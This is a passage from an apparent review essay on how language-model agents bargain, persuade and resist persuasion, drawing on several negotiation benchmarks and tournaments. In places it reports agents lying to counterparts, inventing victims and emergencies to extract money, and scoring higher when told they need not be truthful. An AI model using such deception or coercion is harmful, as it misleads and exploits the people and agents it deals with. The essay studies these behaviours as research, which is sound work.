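|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% (46.3%) | 77.0% (73.6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% (43.4%) | 72.6% (66.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% (33.1%) | 49.6% (45.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% (32.1%) | 57.7% (54.9%) |
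| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% (21.0%) | 57.6% (54.7%) |

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to price discrimination, or charging each buyer a price that depends on what that buyer will pay. A seller can do this by lowering the price in steps instead of keeping it fixed. When selling, o3 opened at 3.04 times its own limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of its remaining margin per round.

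A van seller who followed this pattern and would accept no less than 60 would ask for about 182, then 115, 85 and 71. If buyers take the first price within their limit, one with a limit of 120 pays 115 and one with a limit of 100 pays 85. The seller charges more to the buyer who values the van more, without asking about their limits or arguing. But the first buyer could have waited two more rounds and paid 71, so the method depends on buyers being impatient.

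As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other model and ended its negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. It kept only 11.6 percent of the surplus when buying from o3, while o3 kept 32.3 percent when buying from a copy of itself.

These figures show that o3 charged some models more than others, but not that it charged more when the same product was worth more to the buyer, which is what price discrimination usually means. Bergemann and colleagues point out that o3 took a similar share at every price level, but they compared cheap products with expensive ones. A better test would keep the product and the seller's limit the same and change only the buyer's limit. Making o3 open lower in some runs would also help, since it differs from the other models in many ways besides its opening price.

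The models also had instructions that recommended aggressive opening offers, progressively smaller concessions, and leaving when necessary. The tournament therefore measures how well models follow expert advice, and they might bargain worse without it.

### Trading on someone else's behalf

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), company employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent a Claude agent to pitch and haggle with other people's agents. Participants and their agents also ranked the same ten books. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61 percent of pairs, while guessing would match about half.

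Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. However well an agent bargained, it could still end up with a book that its person didn't want. In MindGames, by contrast, o3 lacked information about its counterpart.

The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the outcomes of the negotiations more than the instructions did. If that holds more widely, the Concordia Contest, which compared only scaffolds, left out the factor that matters most. However, such a comparison depends on which models and instructions the researchers choose, since a strong and a weak model will differ more than two similar sets of instructions. A scaffold can also do more than instructions alone, as the ten-point gain for Claude Opus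 4.5 in PieArena shows.

### What a high deal rate conceals

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models from 2026 and, for comparison, GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Each model negotiated a price 1,800 times, and in a third of these negotiations no deal could benefit both sides. The table covers the other two thirds and compares some of the models with a simple program that gives up 30 percent of its remaining room with every offer. Belief error measures how far an agent's reported estimates of the counterpart were from the truth, where 0 is perfect.

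| Agent | Deal rate | Average share of surplus, failures as zero | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 0.260 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 0.242 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | – |

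GPT-4o-mini did worse than the simple program, while all twelve newer models did better. Gemma 4 31B, a later and larger relative of the model used in the Concordia Contest, came fourth of the 13. These results strongly support the view that the weakness was limited to older or smaller models. But we can learn almost nothing about the newer models from the deal rate. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, closed the most deals but got 17 points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6.

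When two language models negotiate, a low share could mean a weak agent or a stubborn counterpart. Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the counterpart a program with known rules. It has a hidden type, made up of its price limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept a better offer, when it is more urgent, and as the deadline approaches. If it is selling and makes a counteroffer, it sets

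new price = old price − λ × (old price − its limit) + random noise

where λ is higher for an urgent or conciliatory counterpart, lower for an aggressive one, and also depends on how much the agent has conceded. With a limit of 60, a previous price of 90 and λ at 0.2, the next price is about 84. GPT-5.2 then writes a message to go with the price but cannot change it.

Every agent faces the same cases, with the same hidden types and the same random draws, so differences between their results come from the agents. To find out where an agent goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues ran further versions in which they told it more. In one version, the agent received the correct probabilities of each possible type, given what had happened so far. In another, it learned the actual type. They also computed a near-optimal strategy by working backwards from the final round. The gap between the agent's ordinary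 result and that strategy's result then splits into three parts:

inference = result with correct probabilities − ordinary result

uncertainty = result with the type revealed − result with correct probabilities

control = result of the near-optimal strategy − result with the type revealed

Suppose an agent ordinarily gets 60 percent of the surplus, 62 percent when given the correct probabilities for the other party's type, and 75 percent when told the type. The near-optimal strategy gets 80 percent. Of the 20-point gap, 2 points are due to poor inference from the evidence, 13 to what the evidence left uncertain, and 5 to poor use of full information.

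Control made up 98 percent of the gap for GPT-4o-mini, which did badly even when it was given the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 18 percent inference, 53 percent uncertainty and 29 percent control. For Grok 4.20, it was 18 percent inference and 82 percent uncertainty. A large share for uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean the agent bargained badly, because no bargainer could have been certain of the counterpart's type, although a better one might have made offers that revealed more.

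The agents also handled the counterpart's messages badly. The researchers built pairs of counterparts whose messages either reflected their stance or revealed little about it. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the messages were informative, although the extra information should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to friendly messages, which led agents to concede too much, and to pressure, which made their behaviour brittle.

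Over ten rounds, the error in each newer model's beliefs about its counterpart stayed flat or grew. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but only a middling share, so knowing more about the counterpart did not reliably lead to a better price. However, the agents reported these beliefs when asked, and may not have based their offers on them.

The eleven models ranked similarly when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with those of 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of results. The loss from informative messages shrank for all eleven, perhaps because a known market price was a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone.

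### Opening offers and fixed habits

An anchor is a first number that pulls later judgements towards it. A seller who opens at 95 instead of 85 may end up with a higher price. This would be persuasion by framing if the higher opening changed the buyer's idea of a reasonable price, but not if the seller simply had more room to come down.

Ríos and colleagues measured anchoring by having models negotiate with copies of themselves 100 times. They drew the seller's limit at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. Expressed as the seller's share of the surplus, the opening offer and the final price had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

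Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both shares depend on the same two limits. If the seller always opened at 50 and always settled at 45, the correlation would be above 0.9, but no one could tell from those games whether the opening offer had influenced the price. This worry is realistic because Ríos and colleagues found that opening offers clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5 regardless of the seller's limit.

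One result suggests real influence. When the researchers increased the randomness of Claude's output from the lowest setting tested to the highest, the correlation between opening offers and final prices rose from 0.71 to 0.90. More random opening offers should weaken the correlation unless final prices follow them. To settle the question, researchers could randomize the opening offer, keep the limits fixed, and ask the buyer what the item would cost elsewhere as a belief probe.

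Agents can also be rigid in how they concede. Bergemann and colleagues measure this with the concession rate. For a seller it is

concession rate = (current price − next price) / (current price − seller's limit)

and for a buyer it is the matching fraction of the distance to his own limit. A rate near zero means that the agent barely moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low rate as a seller, 0.43 compared with 0.55 for o3. It took a large share of the surplus but also closed the fewest deals of any seller, 91.7 percent.

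Conceding slowly also led to worse results in TERMS-Bench. The simple program that gave up 30 percent of its remaining room to concede with each offer got 38.7 percent of the surplus, while a version that gave up 1 percent got 27.3 percent and closed fewer deals.

Agents can also be rigid by bargaining the same way with everyone. Zhang and colleagues sorted agents into five styles, ranging from those that opened high and held firm to those that accepted early. No agent changed style when it faced a different kind of counterpart, and results varied much more between agents than within them. An agent with a good style can therefore have a high average without adapting much to its counterpart, which may explain how o3 got such good prices but failed at MindGames.

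### How much of this is persuasion

In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart's rules don't depend on what the agent writes, so none of the surplus comes from persuasion. The 17-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro comes entirely from the offers each made and accepted.

Programs that use no language can also bargain well. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers could only make an offer, accept or reject. It tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters under the same rules as its negotiation programs. One of the two strongest programs chose the price with the highest expected value, and the other had learned to imitate good offers. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with these two programs and won none.

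That result is weak evidence about leading models. The largest models were open ones that could run on a single workstation, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, found a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because it kept hitting a 90-second limit. Another, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of the twelve participants on the shippers' side, though this could be due to chance. But the tournament shows that an agent can win surplus with numbers alone.

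Agents in PieArena and the round robin could argue, and both their arguments and their lies may have improved their results. LLM judges in PieArena found lies far more often when only a price was at stake. For o4-mini-high, the rate rose from 6.4 percent in negotiations over several terms to 46.8 percent in price haggling. Agents that lied more than their counterparts got slightly more of the surplus, about 1.9 points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. This correlation doesn't show that lying helped, since more aggressive agents may both lie more and demand more.

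To measure what messages contribute, researchers need to run the same negotiations with and without them. The studies above can't be combined for this purpose, because agents could always send messages in PieArena and the round robin and never in the freight market, which also had different models and rules. The round robin would be easy to adapt, because offers and messages go through separate tools and the message tool could be removed.

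Removing it for both sides would reveal little about persuasion over a price. Two copies of a model average half the surplus in completed deals whether they talk or not. The informative comparison silences one side at a time:

effect of the seller's messages = seller's share when both write − seller's share when only the buyer writes

If the seller gets 70 percent of the surplus when both agents send messages and 64 percent when only the buyer does, the seller's messages raise its share by 6 points. That figure would still include the effects of lies, threats and friendliness. Isolating the effect of the seller's arguments would again require runs with equally long messages that give no reasons.

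When a negotiation covers several terms, an experiment that stops both sides from sending messages is informative, because messages can help the parties find good trades and so increase their joint gain. For example, a seller who says that delivery costs her little may leave both sides better off.

Negotiators can change what the other side believes through their offers alone. A seller who keeps asking for 85 risks losing the sale, so her refusal to go lower is more credible than a message saying she won't. Comparing negotiations with and without messages therefore measures the effect of the messages, but offers can influence beliefs in both cases.

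In the round robin, the seller's limit was above the buyer's for 200 products. Any sale of these products loses money for at least one side, so the right outcome is no deal. Yet when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 never did so when selling to itself. A low offer alone gives a seller no good reason to accept a loss, so either o3's messages persuaded these sellers or they lost track of their limits under repeated low offers. A good first test would be to rerun these products with o3 able to make offers but not write messages. If the sales at a loss continued, its messages would not be the cause.

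## The case that the counterpart decides the outcome

As a buyer, o3 sometimes got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss, but it never got a copy of itself to do so. The difference came from the seller. If persuasion generally works like this, an agent's poor record may reflect little more than whom it had to persuade. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* makes this case with a tournament in which one agent asks another for money.

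### Fifteen agents and $100

The researchers told one agent, the holder, that it had won $100 in a lottery. It could donate or invest the money if it thought this reasonable, but its priority was to keep as much as possible. The other agent, the requester, had to raise money for people in need. It was allowed to make up a story and appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but not to threaten or deceive. Each agent had up to ten turns and wrote private reasoning before every message. An LLM judge recorded each sum the holder committed to. On a random sample of 60 replies, its figures differed from those of human readers by an average of 22 cents.

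The fifteen agents included commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, open models with as few as 4 billion parameters, and two small models that the researchers had trained on persuasive dialogues. Each agent played every other agent in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games.

| Agent | Raised as requester | Gave away as holder |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 1.9% |
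| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 14.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after persuasion training | 19.8% | 83.5% |

The 9.1 percent for Qwen3-8B is misleading because a technical fault ended 35 of its 70 games as requester on the first turn, and the researchers scored these as zero. In the other 35 games, it raised about 18 percent. With that correction, the requesters ranged from about 15 to 32 percent and the holders from 0 to 84 percent.

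### How a round robin separates the two sides

Because every requester faced both strong and weak holders, the researchers could estimate how much each side contributed. They used a method from the study of human relationships, the Social Relations Model. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, explains it with a team in which A trusts B. Perhaps A trusts everyone, perhaps everyone trusts B, or perhaps A trusts B in particular. In the tournament, the same reasoning gives

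transfer = average + holder effect + requester effect + pairing effect + chance

Suppose the average transfer is $21, one holder gives $10 more than average, and one requester raises $5 more than average. We would expect a transfer of $36 when they meet. If they average $50 over many games, the extra $14 is a pairing effect, meaning this requester does unusually well against this holder. With only one game per pair, the $14 could just as well be chance, so Locke notes that separating the two takes repeated measurements. In this tournament, each requester met each holder four or six times.

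Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model. It is crossed because every requester meets every holder. The effects are random because the model treats the agents as draws from a larger population and estimates how widely such agents vary. The variances of the parts add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a share of it. Across all fifteen agents, the holder's share was 46.7 percent, the requester's 2.1 percent and the pairing's 3.0 percent. Nearly all the rest was variation between games with the same two agents.

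A few extreme agents could have produced much of this split, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them. Three holders, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, never gave away more than 2 percent on average. The two models trained for persuasion were at the other extreme.

| Agents included | Holder's share of variance | Requester's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 46.7% | 2.1% |
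| Without the three firmest holders | 41.4% | 3.1% |
| Without the two persuasion-trained agents | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 22.3% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the holder's share is about five times the requester's, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 8.9 times. The holder still matters more, but how much more is uncertain.

Variances also make the gap look larger than it is in dollars, because they are averages of squared differences. A variance 23 times as large means that holders typically differ from one another about 5 times as much as requesters do, or a little over twice as much without the extreme agents. The reported effect sizes imply that transfers had a standard deviation of about $33. Requesters account for only 2 percent of the variance, but that still gives a standard deviation between requesters of about $5. The average transfer was about $21, so replacing an average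 requester with one that is a standard deviation better would raise the takings by almost a quarter.

### Four agents in two pairs

A smaller experiment with four agents shows what a variance share depends on. The researchers used distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output of others, on copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy to ask for money, using 595 turns in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had done so successfully. They trained another to hold on to money, using 842 turns in which Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast had given nothing. The two copies then played each other and the untrained model. The table shows the share of the $100 that changed hands.

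| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

On average, training the holder changed the transfer by 93.75 points, and training the requester changed it by 5.25. The requester's training was worth 8.4 points against one holder and 2.1 against the other, and half the difference between those, 3.15, measures the pairing effect. In a table with two rows and two columns, the shares of variance are proportional to the squares of these three numbers:

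holder's share = 93.75² / (93.75² + 5.25² + 3.15²) = 99.6%

The requester's share is 0.3 percent and the pairing's 0.1 percent. It would be easy to conclude that training a requester is almost useless. But the researchers also tested the two requesters against two other small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and there the training raised transfers from 43.6 to 68.0 percent, a gain of 24.4 points. Suppose those two holders differ from each other by 10 points and there is no pairing effect. Then

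requester's share = 24.4² / (24.4² + 10²) = 86%

The requesters are as skilled as before, but their share has risen from 0.3 to 86 percent because the holders they now face are similar to each other and can be persuaded. In the original table, one holder gave almost everything to any requester, so a better requester could gain only 9.4 more points, and the trained one gained 8.4. The other holder gave nothing to the untrained requester and almost nothing to the trained one.

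The same caution applies to the full tournament. Kenny notes in *Mathematics of the SRM* that the model assumes participants are a sample from a population, and he shows how to correct for their number. In his example, the raw variance between people rises from 1.77 to 2.11 as the group shrinks from six to four, while the corrected variance stays at 1.31. This correction cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. The fifteen agents were a hand-picked mix of leading and very small models, and testing only leading models would give different shares.

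The 24.4-point gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 9 to 40 points. It comes from a second attempt, which used 48 pairs of games. The first attempt used 24 pairs and one different holder, and its 15-point gain could have been chance. Still, the estimated gain from the second attempt is larger than the gap between the best and worst requesters in the tournament once the faulty games are left out. The differences between requesters in the tournament may therefore have been small partly because none of them had been trained specifically for this task on successful examples.

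### A small share does not mean weak persuasion

The requester's share measures how much requesters differ from one another. If all fifteen were equally persuasive, the share would be zero even if every dollar changed hands because of something they wrote. The tournament had no baseline runs in which the requester simply asked for money, so we know that replacing one requester with another changed little, but not how much the requesters' appeals achieved.

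The tournament also measures the holder's giving, which in the Social Relations Model makes the holder the actor and the requester the partner. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (2023) reports extensive actor effects and moderate partner effects in a round robin among human negotiators, meaning that people's behaviour depended strongly on who they were and less on whom they faced. So the holder's identity could be expected to matter more than the requester's, though perhaps not by this much.

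The results differ when the measure is money that both sides compete for. People remember earlier negotiations, so researchers can't just rerun a negotiation between the same two people, as they can with language models. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) instead used twins as stand-ins for each other in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*. According to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018), they recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Ohio and had them haggle over used furniture for cash prizes. While one twin bargained with a stranger, the other bargained with the stranger's twin.

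Who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than differences between individuals did, but among the fifteen agents, the pairing explained only 3 percent. Language models may adapt less to their counterparts, which would fit the fixed bargaining habits seen in price negotiations. But the games also differ, since either party could walk away from the furniture deal, whereas the requester had nothing to refuse.

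### One person or a group

Requesters might all have raised similar amounts because they wrote similar messages. To test this, the researchers had them plead for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. The messages changed, with requesters naming somebody in 80 percent of turns when pleading for one person and in 44 percent when pleading for a group.

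Transfers hardly differed, at 19.8 percent when the plea was for one person and 22.0 percent when it was for a group. All the games lost to the technical fault were in the one-person condition, and leaving them out removes most of the difference. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50, in either direction. That is almost a third of the average transfer, so they could have missed a useful effect. If pleading for one person worked better, however, the advantage was probably no more than about $1.10.

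This is weak evidence that the content of messages doesn't matter. The contrast comes from research on charitable giving, where people supposedly give more to one identifiable victim. A large replication did not find that effect, so the appeal that failed to move language models may not move people either. Both versions were also mostly emotional. By the requesters' own labels, 36 percent of their turns relied on gratitude and rapport, 17 percent on emotion, and 0.6 percent on explicit logical argument. The tournament therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a good argument would have worked better.

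Other features of the messages did correlate with larger transfers, even between agents of the same identity. Requests for a specific dollar amount correlated most clearly. The causation partly runs from transfers to requests, because a holder that starts giving prolongs the game and so receives more requests.

### The first reply

Holders were rarely worn down. They gave nothing in 47 percent of games, everything in 11 percent, and between half and all of the money in only 3 percent. A holder's first turn was a good predictor of the result. Across the fifteen holders, the rank correlation between how often they gave nothing on that turn and how much they lost overall was −0.73.

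Part of that correlation is automatic, since whatever a holder gives on the first turn counts towards its total. The researchers also compared refusals in one half of each holder's games with losses in the other half, and found a correlation of −0.75. Splitting the games removes the effect of luck on both measures in the same game, but not the automatic link. Twenty games per agent were enough to rank the holders nearly as well, so a developer could run a short test before trusting an agent with a budget.

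The size of the first gift also mattered. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less later lost everything in 4 percent of games, compared with 80 percent when it was between $25 and $50. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception among the holders. It refused on only 27 percent of first turns but gave away just 10.8 percent overall, because its first gifts averaged $4.53.

Recognising persuasion was a less reliable defence. Holders were less likely to give money on turns when they named the other side's tactic in their private reasoning. But Claude Opus 4.6 named the tactic on 21.5 percent of its turns, almost as often as Grok 4, and gave away 30 percent of its money, while Grok 4 gave away 0.3 percent.

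### Training a holder to give or refuse

The correlation alone can't show that training makes holders firm or generous, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never declined a request. As a holder, the model gave away 12.4 percent of its money before this training and 83.5 percent after it, against the same opponents and with the same instructions. Its average gift on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

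The training barely improved the model's persuasion. As a requester, it raised 19.8 percent after training. Before training, it raised about 18 percent in the games that worked. A company that trained a sales agent this way could end up with one that is hardly better at selling and much easier to exploit.

The researchers attribute the change to the missing refusals, but they did not train a comparison model on similar dialogues that contained refusals. They had also removed hedging from the dialogues and added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns. Training an agent to open with empathy may make it refuse less often, much as agreeable assistants yield to users in opinion tests. The trained model also ran on different software from the original.

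Distillation moved a holder in the opposite direction. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student gave away 94.8 percent of its money and usually lost everything within about two turns. After training on the Grok transcripts, it gave away 1.0 percent. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one student and two requesters built on the same small model. The transcripts also covered whole games, so the result doesn't show that the first refusal caused the drop.

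These results are stronger evidence that the counterpart can determine the outcome than the variance shares are. Resistance also may not be a fixed property of a model, since a modest amount of training changed it almost completely.

### The earlier game

The tournament built on the game in *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), which eight models played 280 times in January 2026. Every model got a higher rating for resisting than for persuading, mostly because of how the ratings work. Only about a fifth of the money changed hands, so holders as a group had to come out ahead.

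If we average the reported results for each pair, individual requesters raised between 11 and 28 percent, and individual holders gave away between 4 and 37 percent. The range was about twice as wide for holders as for requesters, which is close to the later result without the extreme agents.

Four models played in both tournaments, and all four gave away more in the earlier one.

| Holder | Gave away in the earlier game | Gave away in the later tournament |
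|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.1% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.1 Fast gave no money in the later tournament but was far from unbeatable here. The opponents and the rules were different. The earlier instructions did not forbid deception, and requesters invented people, organisations and emergencies to raise money. In the later tournament, holders also had to reason in private before each reply, which may have helped them. In opinion tests, Zhao and colleagues found that telling the counterpart to think step by step made it slightly harder to persuade. Whatever the reason, how well a holder resists depends on the situation as well as the model.

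Sakhawat and Sadab also report that holders did better when they asked for proof, while explicit refusals were associated with slightly larger losses. This need not conflict with the later finding about first-turn refusal, because the two measure different things. The later tournament counts a holder as refusing if it gives nothing in response to the first request, even if it only asks for a charity's registration number. Holders under heavy pressure also have more occasions to say no, so explicit refusals may be a sign of that pressure more than a cause of the losses.

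A similar problem affects their finding that requesters who obtained three or more gifts raised 61 percent of the money, compared with 22 percent for those who asked once. Small steps may work, but a holder that has given three times was willing to keep giving, so we would see the same pattern even if every requester used the same approach.

It is unclear whether models that persuade well also resist persuasion well. Among the eight models, the rank correlation between the ratings for persuading and resisting was 0.33. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but with so few models the result could easily be chance, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. In the fifteen-agent tournament, the correlation between win rates in the two roles was 0.14, with a range of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. In Roy's tests of belief, by contrast, the most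 persuasive models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. None of these studies has enough models to settle the question, so an agent's skill at selling is not yet a reliable guide to how well it will guard a budget.

### When refusing has a cost

In the extraction game, a holder that rejects every request keeps $100, the best result its instructions allow, whereas a buyer who rejects every price for the van ends up without one. The requester always wants more money, and the holder can't check anything it says. The requester's messages are therefore cheap talk between parties with almost completely opposed interests, and the holder's best response is to ignore them. Requesters can succeed only when holders depart from that strategy, so differences between holders unsurprisingly matter most. This weakens the tournament's relevance to mixed-motive settings more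 than any of its other limits.

The instruction to keep the money matters almost as much. Part of the holder's share may reflect how strictly each model obeys it, and the researchers acknowledge that a neutral instruction might shrink that share. A neutral instruction might also increase the share if models differ widely on what is reasonable to give. Obedience to the instruction is also a less useful guide when an agent can achieve its goal only by agreeing to something.

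Requesters had no evidence to show, nothing like the garage's report on the van. For anyone interested in honest persuasion, this restriction matters more than the ban on deception.

The many games that ended at zero hide differences between requesters, because a strong appeal and a weak one score the same against a holder that never gives. But this explains only a small part of the result, since leaving out the three firmest holders raised the requester's share from 2.1 to just 3.1 percent.

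Evidence from bargaining in which both sides can gain is less one-sided. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations, so outcomes differed mainly in how fast the agents agreed and who gained. When the best models of two companies met, switching which one was the seller changed the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 points. Because the switch changes both the buyer and the seller, it doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

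Messages affected how some of these models divided the surplus. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent, so either the sellers' messages had been persuasive or the buyers' messages had revealed too much about demand. The largest influence on the division was how patient each side was instructed to be, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced. That figure depends on what the researchers chose to vary and by how much.

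A version of the extraction game with mutual gains would need requests that the holder should sometimes grant. Suppose a requester asks for $20 for a project. Half the projects are good and return $35 to the holder, while the rest return nothing. Only the requester knows which kind it has, and it wants the money either way. A holder that starts with $100 keeps $100 by always refusing, averages $97.50 by always agreeing, and averages $107.50 by funding only the good projects.

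Persuasion would then be useful to both sides, since a requester with a good project has to convince the holder that it is good. Some requesters with good projects should be able to attach evidence that those with bad projects cannot produce, and some runs should contain a request with no argument. The instructions should tell holders to end with as much money as they can and let them work out when to give. If Grok 4.1 Fast still turned everyone down, it would finish $7.50 behind a holder that could tell the good projects from the bad.

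## Whether pressing for more gains more than it loses in failed agreements

An agent that refuses every compromise may persuade some counterparts and still lose more from failed negotiations than it gains from successful ones. Low outcome scores like those in the Concordia Contest could therefore come from agents that argue well but refuse to settle.

### A meeting that may not happen

The scheduling negotiations run by Smith and colleagues show this most clearly. Two assistants, each acting for a team leader in the same organisation, have to agree on one of eight slots for a one-hour meeting. Each assistant sees only its own leader's calendar. In all 50 pairs of calendars, each leader's preferred slot clashes with something on the other's calendar, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. In one pair, both leaders are free at 9:00, but the first wants 11:00, when the second is preparing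 for an audit, and the second wants 13:00, when the first has to decide whether to launch a campaign.

The assistants exchange messages, and each keeps a provisional hold on one slot. If the two holds match, the meeting goes ahead at that time. If they still differ after twelve messages, there is no meeting. Neither assistant is told about this limit. The first assistant scores 1 for its leader's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a slot that clashes with its leader's calendar or for no meeting.

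In the baseline runs, the researchers told both assistants to propose the preferred slot and represent their leader's preferences accurately. In the persuasion runs, they told the first assistant to get the preferred slot, to hold on to it unless something significantly changed the situation, and to use persuasion without inventing facts. In the deception runs, they gave it the same goal but said it did not have to be truthful. In the coercion runs, they told it to apply pressure and forbade it to concede.

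| Instruction to the first assistant | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain fairly (baseline) | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Assistants told to persuade got the slot they wanted 13 times as often and ended up no better off. Let P be the share of runs that end in the preferred slot and F the share that end without a meeting. If all the other runs end in an acceptable slot, then

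average score = P + 0.5 × (1 − P − F) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (P − F)

This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027 for the baseline and 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.363 − 0.349) for persuasion, both about 0.51. Each extra success gained half a point over the compromise, each failure lost half a point, and the two were almost equally common. A study that left out the failed negotiations would have reported a rise from 0.51 to 0.78.

The tie depends on the point values the researchers chose. If an acceptable slot were worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, persuasion would be ahead by about 0.06, and at 0.6 it would be behind by about 0.07. The safer conclusion is that the failures cancelled most of the gain, rather than exactly all of it.

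The loss is much clearer for the two sides together. If we score the second assistant the same way, its average falls from about 0.49 to about 0.14, because it gets nothing when it gives in or when there is no meeting. The combined score falls from about 1 to 0.65. The paper's tests of agents that review requests cannot show this tradeoff, because a refusal there leaves the persuader no worse off than if it had not pressed.

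### The same insistence against different counterparts

The overall average does not show how much results differed among the three models that played the second assistant. The table covers the persuasion runs, and its last column applies the formula above.

| Counterpart | Preferred slot | No meeting | Counterpart offered a compromise | Persuader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 62% | 94% | 0.20 |
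| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 23% | 45% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 19% | 37% | 0.72 |

In the baseline runs, scores were close to 0.5 against all three, so pressing gained a lot against GPT-5.4 mini and lost a lot against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude almost never gave up its own leader's time, but it nearly always offered a slot that suited both sides. In at least 56 percent of its runs, it made such an offer and there was still no meeting. The persuader was responsible, since it held its preferred slot to the end in every failed run, whatever the instruction.

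The size of the gains and losses also varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.32 against GPT-5.4 mini, more than any other persuader, but lost 0.47 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grok 4.20 scored zero in all 100 of its runs against Claude. Claude was the only one of the six persuaders that did not lose to Claude. It broke even against a copy of itself and gained a little against the other two models.

An assistant that pressed Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini but accepted Claude's compromise would have averaged about 0.61 across the three. One that pressed all three and settled just before the limit might have reached 0.68, if every counterpart that had not given in by then accepted the compromise. But the assistants could not time a last-minute concession because they did not know when the limit would come, whereas people negotiating a meeting usually have some idea of when they need an answer.

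The persuaders may have had no good argument to make to Claude, so their failures don't show that they argued badly. An honest persuader had to explain why the other leader should move an existing commitment when both leaders were free at another time. A better persuader might have recognised that this was hard to justify and taken the free slot.

### Arguing and holding out

The instruction added to the baseline for the persuasion runs told the assistant both to argue for its preferred time and to refuse to give it up. Either part could have led to the extra meetings at that time, the failed agreements, or both.

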